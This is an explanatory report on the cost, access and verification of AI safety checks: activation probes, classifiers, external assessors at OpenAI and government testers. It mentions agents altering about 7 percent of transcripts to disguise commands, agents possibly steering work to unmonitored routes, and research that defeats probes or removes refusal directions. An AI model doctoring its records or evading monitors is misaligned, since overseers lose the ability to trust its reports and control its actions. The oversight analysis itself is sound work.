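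In tree search, the cost of a safety check depends on what examines each node. The *SingProbe Technical Report* tested a probe on branches of unfinished answers. The researchers generated 24 branches of 64 tokens from each of 16 harmless beginnings that sometimes led to harmful continuations. The probe scored all 384 branches using activations the model had already computed, so it needed no extra forward pass and added almost no computation. Discarding the half with the highest scores reduced the share that another model judged unsafe from about 76 percent of all branches to 53 percent of the remaining ones.

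A classifier processes every node and a world model generates a prediction for each one, so both need more computing as the search grows. The table compares the computing for each check with what Gemma 3 27B needs to generate a 1,000-token answer. It assumes a search of 50 nodes, with 200 tokens per node, 200 per prediction and 500 per explanation of an activation. It also assumes that models the size of Gemma 3 27B generate the predictions and explanations. The middle column gives estimates based on operation counts, and the published figures are for other models.

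| Check | Extra computing (estimated) | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on every token | 0.0013% | Measured in the *SingProbe Technical Report*: under 0.5% more time per token |
| Probe on 50 search nodes | 0.013% | No measurement of delay |
| Probe on every token, 5% escalated to a 4B classifier | 0.63% | Estimated by Anthropic for its production system: about 1% |
| Jacobian lens on every token, one layer | 5.6% | None |
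| 4B classifier on every token | 12.5% | Estimated by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues for Claude 3.5 Haiku guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet: about 25% |
| 4B classifier on 50 search nodes | 125% | None |
| Written prediction for each of 50 search nodes | 1,000% | Measured by Zhao and colleagues without a tree: 3.15 to 6.31 times as many tokens per task |
| Written explanation of 50 sampled activations | 2,500% | None |
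| Written explanation of one activation per token | 50,000% | None |

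## Who has the access that these checks need?

Normally, only the developer of a closed model can read its activations, and customers get little besides text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, can read its activations. In 2026, several developers let outside assessors read raw chains of thought and test unreleased models. Goodfire is the clearest case of an outsider reading a closed model's internal signals, and its agreement with OpenAI dates only from November.

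### Six levels of access

| Access | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Checks on requests, answers and commands | Every customer |
| Token probabilities | Checks on how confident the model was in each word | Customers of services that return them |
| Written reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitoring | The developer and some outside assessors |
| Activations through a host | Probes and steering, where the host allows them | Users of research services |
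| Weights | Any probe or edit, attribution graphs, and reruns of old sessions | The developer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Weights, training data and staff | Evidence about why a model behaves as it does and which checks are switched on | The developer |

In the disk example, suppose a firm uses a closed model through an API, the interface that lets its software send requests to the model. The firm can block the delete command, but it can't train a probe to tell whether the agent represented the snapshots as the user's only backups. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could try to train one.

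Token probabilities give away more than they seem to. Let x be the last layer's rescaled activation, $w_i$ the row of $W_U$ for token i, and bars averages over the vocabulary. The prediction formula then implies

$$\log p_i - \overline{\log p} = (w_i - \bar w)\cdot x$$

With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a width of 8,192, this gives 200,000 equations for 8,192 unknowns. A customer who collected the full list of probabilities for enough different prompts could recover x up to an unknown linear change of coordinates. A linear probe learns its own weights, so it works in any of these coordinates, and the customer could train one on the last layer without access to the activations. However, the last layer would be a poor place to look for a plan, because the last few layers mostly represent the next token. Services that return probabilities also usually return only the few highest.

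Access to training data and staff matters because researchers often can't confirm a suspicion from the weights alone. For example, Anthropic's researchers had to search the training data to confirm why Claude Opus 4.6 had taken some users for native Russian speakers.

Checks on a search program need none of this, because whoever runs the program already has the search tree. But a customer who buys search as a finished feature, such as Gemini's Deep Think, doesn't run the program and normally gets only the answer. An outsider would need the developer's logs to check this search, and those logs are less sensitive than weights but may contain a lot of raw reasoning.

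### Open weights, hosts and stand-ins

A company with an open-weight model has permission to read everything, but it may not have the hardware to do so. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Many companies pay a hosting firm to run the model. The host can read the activations in every customer's session, while the customer usually gets only text. A customer that wants to run its own probe can save the text and rerun selected sessions on a copy of the same weights, provided the host used those weights. If the host stores them at lower precision, the probe's results will probably still hold, since Duan found that lower precision rarely weakened a probe much.

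For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activations as a proxy. The small model computes those activations from the text, so a probe on them is an unusual kind of text monitor. It might detect that a session concerns somebody's only backups, but it can't show what the closed model computed about them.

### How software reads an activation

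The usual tool is a hook, a function that the serving software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes its work.

1. The operator attaches the function to a layer, for example layer 40.
2. On each forward pass, the software hands the function that layer's activations.
3. The function scores them, copies them, or returns altered ones for the later layers to use.
4. Because a server processes many requests together, the operator's code matches each activation to the request it came from.

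The same hook can run a probe or apply a steering edit. Anyone who controls the serving program can install the hook, although fast serving software may need a plug-in first, as vLLM does.

A remote research service lets people do this without owning the hardware. The host keeps the model, and the researcher sends instructions about what to read or change. In April 2025, Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* described one such platform, Goodfire's Ember, as offering direct, programmable access to a model's internal workings. A host can offer this only for models whose weights it holds, so the developer of a closed model would have to provide the service or give somebody else the weights.

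### Why developers restrict access

One reason is that a rival can train its own model to imitate a stronger one, and raw reasoning or full token probabilities are more useful for this than finished answers. Anyone who obtained the weights would have the model itself. Full probabilities would also reveal the model's width, because the lists in the example above would vary in only 8,192 independent directions, however many the customer collected.

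Access can also weaken the safeguards. A person who can edit activations can remove the direction that makes a model refuse, as Arditi and colleagues did. Reading activations is less dangerous than editing them, but it still carries risk if the reader also has access to the detector. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's recall, the share of cases it catches, to zero, using either access to the probe or control over the model's training. This is a good reason to withhold a probe's weights and live scores from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an assessor who has promised confidentiality.

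Activations from live traffic also raise privacy problems. They preserve much of the content of the user's text, so a company that shares them is in effect sharing parts of the conversation. The explanation that called a user a native Russian speaker, for example, came from activations.

Trade secrets come up most often in the 2026 agreements. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. In the exercise it describes, the outside researchers were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. These precautions make it hard to take weights or logs, but they don't prevent researchers from remembering what they saw.

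### Investigators who could not query the model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, usually works without access to model weights. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used the model through an API, with access to the raw chain of thought and to a second version of the model that METR calls "railfree". METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

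Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others.

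The team didn't have access to the main model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Henry quotes METR as writing that it couldn't query this model, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either. The team could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the main model in the same situation with one condition changed.

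It also meant that nobody could recover the model's activations by rerunning it on the saved text. Such a rerun needs accurate text as well as a working model. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making one command look like another. All the alterations it found were small, but rerunning the model on an altered transcript could produce activations that the model never had.

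Henry found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91 pages. He builds probes and would like investigators to use them, but he quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long chains of thought. Even with access to the model, six days might have produced some leads about the agents' motives but little proof. The investigators already had more text than they could read, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable.

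According to The Decoder, METR has since said that for a thorough investigation, investigators need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. An investigator who could run the models only through an API would still have no access to their activations.

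### The assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted by the blogger Zvi, and on press reports.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
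|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, training data, monitoring systems, and queries to training checkpoints | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, recorded sessions and monitoring records | A single training run |
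| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Known risks and odd behaviour during training | Internal models and signals from training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work is the most relevant to hidden planning. Its team of six will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access to checkpoints as the ability to query them. Queries are enough to test whether a model can subvert a task without writing down its reasoning. Apollo would also need a probe's scores to test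 whether the probe would catch such a model, and access to the monitoring systems may or may not include those scores.

METR can choose what to look for within its training run, but the run may be poorly suited to judging activation probes. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning did not use the probes. If that is still true, the monitoring records will contain no probe scores. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the monitors, but not yet on its scope.

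Goodfire has access to the internals of OpenAI's models, whereas the other assessors' terms don't make clear whether they have such access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use signals from inside the models to find problems that conventional monitoring may miss. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and will report mainly to OpenAI, so this is closer to consulting than to an audit, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. IT之家 also relays a report that OpenAI had earlier discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion.

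Critics say all of this falls well short of what an employee can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Zvi welcomes the agreements as a start but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

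Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own terms support the objection. In October, METR proposed that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than this proposal.

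OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. That could be a lot of access, and it is more useful than Slack for testing a probe, though an informal conversation may be the quickest way to learn that somebody has switched a probe off.

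The publication terms also affect what outsiders can conclude. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and can keep supporting evidence out of the public reports. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that this could make it hard for others to review how Apollo reached its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to hide findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its report. Apollo can publish information from an employee only after establishing it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI.

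### What governments can see

Government testers have also depended on what companies agree to show them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary agreements. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can choose whether to include access to activations.

The UK institute's access has varied by developer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for signs that they would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. A test like this may find suspicious reasoning less often in one model than in another because the testers could read less of that model's reasoning.

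A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the plaintiff would need unusual expertise to know which activations to request.

### Verifying that a promised check runs

A customer who sees a refusal can't tell whether an activation probe, a text classifier or the model's own training caused it, because all three can produce the same message. An outsider can test their combined effect by sending harmful requests, but only if the company makes the final version available for long enough. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards. The UK institute couldn't verify this for the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

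METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports the two groups' estimate that about 75 to 94 percent of traffic from internal agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

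Coverage limits what even a good monitor can achieve. If a share c of traffic gets checked, the monitor catches a share d of the misbehaviour it sees, and misbehaviour is equally common everywhere, then

$$\text{share of all misbehaviour caught} = c \times d$$

If d = 0.9, the result is 68 percent at 75 percent coverage and 85 percent at 94 percent coverage. It would be worse if agents could steer their work towards unmonitored routes, and the researchers found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The estimate describes the system on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI has the full 61-page report, but the public has only a summary.

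An inspection like this shows what the system was doing during the visit. To verify an activation probe on later traffic, a developer and an assessor could use spot checks:

1. The developer logs the text of each session and the probe's scores as it serves the model.
2. Each day it gives the assessor a hash of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry.
3. The assessor picks sessions at random.
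4. The two sides rerun those sessions through a stored copy of the model, recompute the scores and compare them with the log.

The scores should be close but not identical, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they process requests in different groups. If the probe had skipped 5 percent of the logged sessions and the developer had left those scores blank or made them up, a random sample of 59 sessions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one skipped session. The same calculation gave the figure of 59 harmless cases for setting a threshold.

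If the scores matched, the assessor would have good evidence that the developer had computed them by the end of the day. The match wouldn't prove that an alarm stopped anything, so the assessor would also have to compare the alarms with records of blocked answers and commands. The developer could still leave whole sessions out of the log. Comparing the number of tokens in the log with the number on customers' bills would expose large omissions in paid traffic, but there may be no bills for internal use.

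Random sampling would also expose private conversations to the assessor. Secure computation might avoid this by letting a protected system compare the scores and report only whether they match. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial that used secure computation to protect the test questions in a confidential biosecurity benchmark. The computation itself took just over a minute. Checking a probe on live traffic, however, would require repeatedly running a very large model inside the protected system.

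Checks on tree search are easier to verify. If the operator logs every branch and uses a fixed rule, such as "prune any plan that deletes a backup", an assessor can apply the rule to the log and check that the program pruned the right branches, without access to weights or activations. The assessor would still need assurance that the log was complete, and a sandbox or a person to determine whether something named "snapshots" was a backup.
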